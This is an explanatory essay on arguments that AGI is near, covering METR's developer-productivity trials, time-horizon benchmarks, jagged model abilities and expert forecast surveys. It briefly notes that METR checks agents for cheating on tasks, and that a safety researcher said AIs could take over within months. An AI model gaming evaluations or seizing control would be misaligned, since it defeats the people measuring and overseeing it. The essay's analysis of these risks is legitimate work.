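Doubts about users' judgement are as old as chatbots. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and applied a rule that turned the sentence into a reply, changing "my" to "your". A user who typed that she was unhappy might be asked whether "coming here" would help her not to be unhappy. If ELIZA found no keyword, it used a stock phrase inviting the user to go on.

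The reactions dismayed Weizenbaum. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, started a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he wrote that he hadn't realised how quickly such a simple program could induce delusions in quite normal people. The "ELIZA effect" is now the usual name for the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has.

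The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that much of the excitement about AGI rests on this effect. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he called large language models "deeply flawed imitators that are preying on the Eliza effect", according to R&D World. He is right that the feeling of talking to a mind proves little, because people had that feeling about ELIZA. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of users would feel awe at a system close to AGI, and 60% would feel it at a fluent system far from AGI. Feeling awe then multiplies the odds that AGI is close by 90/60, or 1.5. A person who started at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) would move to about 27% (odds of 1.5 to 4).

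But the ELIZA effect doesn't explain Tornhill's software. ELIZA seemed to make sense because its users read meaning into its replies, whereas whether a program runs doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it.

Users who have written a working program with an AI tool can still be wrong about the tool. *AIでドーピングしたコンサルの実力は*, a Japanese news report from HeadTopics, describes an experiment by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues with 573 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who weren't data scientists. The researchers randomly assigned them to training in either GPT-4 or web search, then gave them data-science tasks. The GPT-4 group did better on every task. Afterwards, its members also had a higher opinion of AI than the web-search group and were more likely to expect GPT-4 to solve problems that it couldn't.

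### METR's trials with software developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether people can tell how much AI speeds them up. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had very high standards for accepting changes.

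Each developer listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin for each task to decide whether to allow AI. Because the tasks were fixed in advance, the researchers could compare how long they took. Earlier experiments had often counted lines of code or code changes, which can increase without anyone getting more done. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models of the time.

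The quantity of interest was the proportional change in completion time:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A value of −0.5 means that tasks take half as long when AI is allowed. Across 246 tasks, *S* came out at +0.19.

| | Change in time with AI | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
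| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers were slower with AI, but after weeks of using it they still thought they had been faster. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. It is more certain that they misjudged their speed, because even a 2% slowdown would mean their estimate was off by 22 percentage points.

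The slowdown doesn't apply to everyone who writes software. These developers knew their own code very well, which left AI less to add, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the result and found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to this setting. They said other people could benefit from the same tools, and that later models might well speed up these developers.

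METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the raw results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR doesn't trust these figures, because by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without it. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and two with AI. Holding back such tasks can hide the benefit of AI. For example, if AI halves the time a developer needs for five of ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, it saves her a quarter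 of her time overall. But if she submits only the other five, the experiment will record no benefit.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One participant didn't finish any of the tasks he had to do without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR therefore thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it couldn't say by how much. It also thinks its new estimates are probably too low. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts that presented the 18% as a finding. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimated an overall speed-up of about 20%, but only by deliberately choosing high values to see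 how much of the speed-up selection could be hiding. METR continued to warn that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

Those estimates kept rising. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent claimed to be three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more *valuable* their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who gets an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week hasn't gained a week if her project hardly needed the dashboard.

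METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Their estimates may have been more accurate, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the resulting work in only two cases, and was confident that both people were exaggerating.

People inside AI companies report even bigger gains. In October 2026, Anthropic staff using its best internal model estimated an average gain of about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, treated these estimates, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its reasons were that staff had answered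 without much effort and that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that an earlier fourfold figure, if true, would be a reason to shorten timelines radically, and that Anthropic should therefore explain what it takes such a number to mean or leave it out.

### Jaggedness, and what today's model says about the next

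Even someone who judges today's model accurately may get the next one wrong, because AI ability is jagged, meaning that a system can be superb at some hard tasks and poor at easy ones. Inferring general competence from one brilliant performance therefore often fails with AI. The inference is natural because people's abilities tend to go together. Anyone who can prove a difficult theorem, for example, can almost certainly follow instructions for filling in a form.

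Cowen's claim about o3 ran into this kind of trouble within a day. In *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, Marcus gathered examples of the model's mistakes, including a test in which it got only about 87% of additions right. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually enthusiastic about AI, discussed Cowen's post in *On Jagged AGI*, under the heading "Feeling the AGI", and thought o3 was at best a "jagged" AGI. Marcus had long called the same thing "pointillistic". He thinks a language model does well when a question is close enough to examples in its training data, and often fails when the question differs in some subtle way.

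Models had become far more capable by November 2026, but their abilities were still uneven. That month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The Uruguayan newspaper El País reports in *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software* that the formal proof ran to more than 17 million lines and that several independent programs accepted it. El País also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 produced acceptable work on 99 (41.25%) of the 240 jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real jobs that clients had given to freelancers. A user who gave the model one of the other 141 would have formed a very different impression from Alpöge's.

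The systems' performance is also uneven within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

Ilya Sutskever, who introduced the phrase "feel the AGI", said in Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that he found it hard to reconcile models' excellent test results with their much smaller economic impact. He gave the example of asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and the user can go back and forth between the two.

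Sutskever suspected that part of the cause was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and a score for each attempt is used to adjust it. Companies want their models to do well on the published tests, so they end up choosing training problems that resemble those tests. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first, only more so, and that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

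If he is right, a spectacular result is good evidence that a company can train a model to do one kind of task, but much weaker evidence that the model will soon do everything else. His example of the two bugs is dated, since he gave it in the month that programmers later identified as the turning point for coding agents. His explanation may be less dated, since models' abilities were still very uneven in late 2026.

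Weak spots can improve quickly, though. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents went from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that he expects AGI within a couple of years. He expects it to still be jagged, but good enough even at its weakest for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. So the disagreement is about whether the weak spots will improve enough, and how soon, which one user's experience of one model can't settle. METR's time horizons are an attempt to measure progress more systematically, by tracking the length of the tasks that successive models can complete.

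### The believers' reply

Believers say that many people who aren't impressed haven't used the right systems. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, made this argument in a widely read essay in February 2026. A critic may have tried a free chatbot once in 2024, caught it inventing a reference, and not used one since. Free versions often use weaker models, limit how long the model can work on a problem, or leave out the tools that make an agent useful.

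The gap between casual and serious use is huge. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and that the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Someone who types a few questions into a free chatbot has little basis for dismissing these researchers' impressions of AI.

Research has a similar problem because it takes so long. METR's first trial ended in June 2025, and its results were already becoming outdated when they came out in July. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant could believe AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but found this much harder to believe of the newer models, which needed far less guidance. He thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result in another three months. The consultants' experiment is an even clearer case, since it tested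 GPT-4 but did not appear until 2026.

Believers can add that a model's failures go out of date faster than its successes. If a model could write a working program last year, its successor almost certainly can too, so old successes remain a fair guide to the least that current AI can do. But the successor may also manage tasks that the earlier model couldn't, so an old list of failures tends to make current AI look worse than it is.

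This is a good reply to anyone who uses the 2025 slowdown to argue that AI doesn't help programmers now, but it's a weaker defence of users' judgement. The developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed while using some of the best tools then available. With better models, people who feel faster are more likely to be right, but they aren't obviously better at judging how much faster they are. METR's survey suggests that people were still making large overestimates in 2026.

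The reply can also become untestable if believers blame every disappointing result on the wrong model, the wrong settings or an unskilled user. They can avoid this by naming the model and the task beforehand and saying what result would count against their view.

### What a fair test would look like

The researcher who writes the blog Future of Being Human asked Fable 5 for a paper on AI and higher education, using a single prompt. In *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research*, he calls the result "superficially very good", but on inspection it leaned on secondary sources and drew some doubtful conclusions from published work. He then had the model build on his own research, where he could tell good work from bad. *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing* reports that, after almost two days of detailed feedback and checking, this produced a paper with an original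 contribution that was nearly fit to submit to a journal.

A tax accountant who has just been amazed by a new model could test that impression. She picks 20 jobs from last year whose correct answers she knows, and writes down how many she expects the model to get right and how much time it will save her. She tosses a coin for each job to decide whether to use the new model or last year's model, and times herself. A colleague marks the results without knowing which model produced them. If the new model does as well as she predicted, she has a good reason to trust her impression, at least about tax.

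METR tried something similar with a group in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant the same task, making a program for training a model run faster. They randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and allowed each of them eight hours of active work. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

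This design avoids the worst problems of METR's second trial. Participants don't choose the task, so they can't hold back the ones where AI helps most, and nobody has to work without AI. But it compares a new model with an older one, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. A computer could also score the task, and Sutskever's account suggests that training has helped models most on tasks of that kind. A fairer test would use several kinds of task, including some where quality is hard to measure. It would also help to ask participants afterwards how much faster they thought they had been, as METR did in 2025.

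None of this would show whether someone can predict what later models will be able to do. To test that, the accountant could look at the jobs the new model failed and write down which ones she expects the next model to manage, and by when. After three or four models, she would know whether her predictions are any good.

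## The argument from trends, and the forecasts it yields

Many people who believe AGI is near extrapolate from published measurements rather than from their own impressions of successive models. They argue that some measure of AI ability has grown steadily for years, that it will keep growing, and that at a high enough level it amounts to AGI. The growth so far is mostly documented, but it is harder to show that it will continue or that the measure has much to do with AGI.

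### Counting orders of magnitude

The best-known version of the argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, until the company fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, so he had money at stake in the prediction.

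Aschenbrenner counted "OOMs", or orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) gives his estimates. The computing power behind leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithms were becoming more efficient at the same rate. The two gains multiply:

10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10 times a year

Four years of this would give 10,000 times as much "effective compute". He also expected gains from "unhobbling", which means letting a model make better use of what it can already do, for instance by turning a chatbot into an agent with tools.

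He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler. Another jump of that size by 2027 would produce something like an expert worker, so he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He didn't give a probability, and he accepted that a shortage of data, slower progress in algorithms or tighter funding could break the trends.

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) found the essay useful but warned that it relied heavily on speculation, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thought its assumptions needed more scrutiny. The essay's main weakness is that Aschenbrenner measured trends in the inputs to models, but nobody had measured the resulting abilities in years of schooling. GPT-4 knew more chemistry than almost any high-schooler but would have been worse than most of them at running a week-long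 project, so the comparison was loose even in 2023, and it gives little idea of what 10,000 times more effective compute should add.

By 2026, believers could point to trends in what models can do. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania quotes a critic who wrote that METR's measurements and similar ones "show rapid, exponential growth in recent years" and that extending them suggests very short timelines. Hanania, who prefers market indicators, replied that such graphs can mislead. METR's chart is by far the most famous of these graphs. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes it as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, who search it for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down.

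### How METR measures a time horizon

Models soon get nearly everything right on an ordinary test, and their scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, avoids this problem by rating every task by how long it takes a skilled person. This puts one-minute tasks, eight-hour tasks and the models that can do them on the same scale.

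METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task, though METR relies on estimates for some tasks. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve that relates success to length. One way to write the curve is:

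odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*k*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1 to 1.

People often misread the two hours in a two-hour horizon, which is how long the tasks take a person. The AI usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from even. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

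*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists values from METR's chart: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

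METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to one half, and it was running out of them. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest, so its 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer, and ability on tasks that a computer can check was still growing exponentially.

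### From 16 hours to a working month

Forecasters often extrapolate to a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reported that models might reach it by 2030 if horizons kept doubling every seven months, as they had on average since 2019. More recent doublings have taken about four months.

Going from 16 hours to 167, a working month, takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167 / 16)). That is about 13.5 months if each doubling takes four months, and 24 if each takes seven. Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, models would reach a working month in about the middle of 2027 on the faster trend and in spring 2028 on the slower one.

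The choice of starting point matters at least as much as the speed.

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours (top of the interval for Opus 4.6) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 16 hours (Mythos Preview, 50% success) | 3.4 | 13.5 months | 24 months |
| 5 hours (bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6) | 5.1 | 20 months | 35 months |
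| 4 hours (Mythos Preview, 80% success) | 5.4 | 22 months | 38 months |

### Has the growth been as steady as it looks?

Other measurements support the general pace. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a separate set of machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers domains including self-driving and computer use, also finds similar exponential trends beyond METR's own software tasks, but warns that much of this data is less robust.

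The level of the time horizon is far less certain than its growth rate. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 38 hours on WeirdML, three times METR's figure for the same model. Even METR's growth rate depends partly on its choice of tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people, and that many of them came from its own circle. METR says its times are probably too long, because its testers lack the background that someone doing the job would have. If every human time were twice what it should be, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. AI would then reach tasks that take a person a working month one doubling later than forecast, a delay of four to seven months. An error that grew with task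 length would affect the forecast more, because the extrapolation depends on the longest tasks.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a subtler problem by re-analysing 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time barely made tasks harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the apparent speed of progress in 2023 and 2024 may come from how the scale works. This doesn't explain the growth since then, which took place in a range where each doubling added roughly the same difficulty.

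### What could stop it or speed it up

METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It rejects the S-shaped curve that many technologies follow, arguing that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential and gives almost no information about where the curve will level off. The exponential fit is a sensible way to describe the data, but for the same reason the data can't rule out a plateau.

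Progress could plateau because training becomes too expensive. Aschenbrenner's growth rate for computing power, half an order of magnitude a year, is a tenfold increase every two years. If all of that growth had to come from spending, a company that spent $1 billion on training this year would have to spend $1 trillion in six years. Cheaper chips would only delay spending on that scale. Megan Kinniment, who works on the measurements at METR, told IEEE Spectrum in 2025 that technological bottlenecks or a shortage of training data could also slow progress.

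AI might instead speed up its own development. METR's examination of Anthropic produced the strongest evidence for this so far. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, at least on easily measured tasks. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better one.) METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

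Some of the evidence was a graph of scores that included three unreleased models. Their scores make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed, though Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust. The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR ruled out extra computing power, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, the trend will slow when spending slows.

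METR's tests of public models had less dramatic results. One test was based on a contest in which volunteers had been competing to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each 1% reduction in training time cost about $2,500 of human effort, then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. These models were weaker than the ones Anthropic was using internally by October, so the results don't contradict the later estimate. But they show that AI could do useful research and still be poor value beyond a small budget.

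A small amount of feedback greatly changes long-range forecasts. Suppose the next doubling takes four months, and compare three cases: each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Length of task, starting from 16 hours | Doublings speed up | Steady | Doublings slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 12 months | 13.5 months | 15 months |
| A working year | 21 months | 28 months | 38 months |
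| Ten working years | 26 months | 41 months | 67 months |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart within the next year, but their predicted dates for the longest tasks differ by more than three years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an infinite number of them fit into 40 months, so the curve predicts tasks of unlimited length by then. No real process can follow such a curve to that point. Forecasters have very little data for choosing among the cases. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives the forecasts' sensitivity to this choice as a reason to prepare both for superintelligence in 2027 and for the possibility that it doesn't arrive then.

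### Half the time, on tidy tasks

Even if horizons keep growing, someone still has to show that a long horizon amounts to AGI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main problem with this kind of AI. Professional work such as preparing tax returns requires a much higher success rate.

The published figures for Mythos Preview show how much the bar matters. Its horizon was about 16 hours at 50% success and 4 hours at 80%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and 16 / 4 is also 4, so *k* in the formula is about 1 and the odds of success are roughly 16 hours divided by the length of the task. If this held at higher rates, the horizons would be:

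| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | about 50 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |

The last two rows are only an illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Believers can reply that a stricter standard delays the forecast without changing its direction. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and going from 4 hours to 16 takes only two doublings. Nobody has shown that a 99% horizon would grow at a similar rate. A low success rate also matters less when answers are easy to check, as they often are with code.

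METR's tasks are also much tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. They rarely involve other people, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR says a horizon of eight hours therefore doesn't mean AI can do everyone's job, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In its November update, according to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

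Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, got a similar result with its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, and none met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, makes the most detailed case that benchmarks exaggerate what AI agents can do. OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed at real research tasks of different lengths. From this data, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools in OpenAI's case. Extrapolations of METR's trend give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

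Some of this gap comes from whose time the researchers measure. An expert who knows the code might finish a task up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, and adjusting for the full tenfold difference reduces the gap to a factor of three or four. Even without that adjustment, a gap that stayed at a factor of 33 would delay the forecast by only about 20 months, the time that five doublings take at the recent pace.

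But Naam also finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. If this continues, the benchmark trend will become less and less useful as a guide to real research. Four months is a short period, though, and the agents look better by a less demanding standard. Their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. The believers' forecast would be much better supported if the task length at 80% success began to grow as fast as the benchmark trend.

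There is also no obvious time horizon at which an AI would count as AGI. Most month-long projects involve working with other people, and METR's main tasks don't. It isn't clear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project, or how much help from a manager it would be allowed. Some people argue that a real AGI would have no limit, since people can keep a project going for decades. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that readers were wrong to take METR's study as proof of AGI within five years, because it showed little about AGI and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts. A forecaster can use the trend line to estimate when AI will be able to do a month-long software task, but estimating when AGI will arrive also requires a judgement about everything the tasks leave out.

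### What forecasters expect

These judgements vary widely. The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the scenario "AI 2027", builds detailed models of how AI might automate its own development. Mowshowitz's discussion of the group's November update implies that it sees at least an even chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research by the end of 2027. He himself puts the chance at a little under half.

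In July 2026, Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives much later dates.

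Two surveys of AI researchers are useful for comparison, though both are older. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts questioned 2,778 published researchers in late 2023, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported answers from 475 people in 2025.

| Forecast | Who answered | Milestone | Median date or other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | a small specialist team | AI that fully automates AI research | at least even odds by the end of 2027 |
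| Metaculus, July 2026 | about 1,800 volunteers | "weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | about 1,900 volunteers | "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | superforecasters | AGI on a demanding definition, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI experts | the same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | published AI researchers | machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
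| AI Impacts, late 2023 | published AI researchers | every occupation could be fully automated | 2116 |
| AAAI, 2025 | mostly academics | AGI from scaling up current methods | no date; 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |

### Why the dates are decades apart

The AI Impacts survey is the clearest example of how much wording can change a forecast. Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can outperform people at every task, it should be possible to automate every occupation. Yet the median date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though the two groups of respondents came from the same population. "Every occupation" probably makes people think of surgeons and priests, while "every task" sounds more like a technical problem. Whatever the reason, neither date can be a precise measure of what AI researchers believe.

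Milestones that sound alike can also require very different things. Metaculus's "first general AI system" must, among other things, be able to direct a robot to assemble a model car, a requirement that doesn't apply to its "weakly general" system. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so a single profession that AI was slow to master could delay it for years. An AI that automated AI research in 2027 might meet the AI Futures Project's standard long before it could meet the institute's.

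Some dates depend on a condition that headlines tend to omit. The institute's experts gave an 80% median chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and their median date of 2050 applies only if it does. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5, a rough calculation because it combines medians from two questions), and the date by which they think AGI is more likely than not is some years later. The AI Impacts questions also asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so anyone who expected a war or a long pause in AI development was supposed to ignore that possibility.

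Forecasters may also be predicting what other people will say. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI before 2100 asked whether most panellists would *agree* that it existed. A panellist can be confident that AI will do nearly everything and still expect colleagues to disagree about whether to call it AGI. The institute had to revise an earlier report after readers noticed that it misdescribed a question of this kind.

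Forecasts also depend on who is asked. People who build AI timelines for a living often took up the work because they already thought AGI might be close, and Metaculus users choose which questions to answer. AI researchers know the technology, but few of them have practice in forecasting. Superforecasters have that practice, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, which may not help much with a date as distant as 2047. No group has a track record of forecasting AGI, so it is hard to decide which to trust.

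Finally, the forecasts were made in different months. The institute's panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR published its findings about Anthropic. Many people shortened their timelines when they appeared. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said AIs could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thought some of these people were overreacting and others were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting much the same thing for months.

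### The shrinking meaning of "long timelines"

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compared these disagreements with older ones in her 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. She recalls that it used to be bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might arrive in the first half of this century. Her example is an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending the view that there was a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Those who disagreed could say that it was much too far off to be worth preparing for. She thinks this was a perfectly sensible debate to have at the time.

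Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, as a good example of someone with long timelines. His median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, a forecast that would have counted as bold in 2016. The institute's experts, who seem cautious compared with the AI Futures Project, give about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

A person can therefore reject every forecast of AGI within the next five years and still expect it within the working life of today's students. People can still disagree about a lot, including whether governments need emergency powers now or have time to train more safety researchers. But someone who expects AGI in 2045 can no longer use that date to argue that preparing would be a waste of time, as people with long timelines did in 2016.

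## The argument from what insiders say, and how it reaches the public

Few people have time to check a forecast of AGI for themselves. Most rely on someone who seems to be in a position to know, and nobody seems better placed than the people building the systems. Believers therefore often argue from what those people say:

1. People at the leading AI companies have evidence that outsiders lack.
2. They sincerely report what they think it shows.
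3. Many of them agree that AGI is near.
4. So outsiders should move towards their view.

It is reasonable to rely on insiders in this way. Someone who lives below a volcano doesn't have to understand seismographs to leave when the geologists do. But the argument only shows that outsiders should raise their estimate of the chance that AGI is near, and how much they should raise it depends on how well the premises hold up.

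The journalist Ezra Klein relied on this argument in March 2025, when he interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former Biden White House adviser on AI, for his *New York Times* podcast. Klein said that "person after person" from AI companies and government had been coming to him "saying: It's really about to happen". His sources expected AGI within two to three years, according to *Q&A* (2025), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, noticed that Klein gave almost no other reason for his confidence apart from a good experience with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports.

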